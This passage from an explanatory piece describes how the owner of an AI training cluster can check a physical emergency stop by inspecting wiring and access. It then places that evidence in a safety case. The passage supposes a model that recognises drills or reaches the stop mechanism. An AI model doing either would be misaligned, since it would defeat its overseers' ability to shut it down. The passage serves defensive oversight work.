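The owner therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Inspectors from outside the team can trace the wiring from the button to the breakers, list every account that can change the stop, and confirm that no software on the cluster has access to it. If the breakers physically disconnect the servers and the model cannot affect the breakers, the stop will work whether or not the model recognises a drill. Drills are still needed to find worn parts and untrained staff.

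This evidence belongs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. An owner can limit that difficulty by basing the argument for the stop on equipment instead of the model's behaviour. People have to gather new evidence about behaviour for each new model, but an inspection of the breakers remains valid until somebody changes the wiring or gives the software a new way to reach them.
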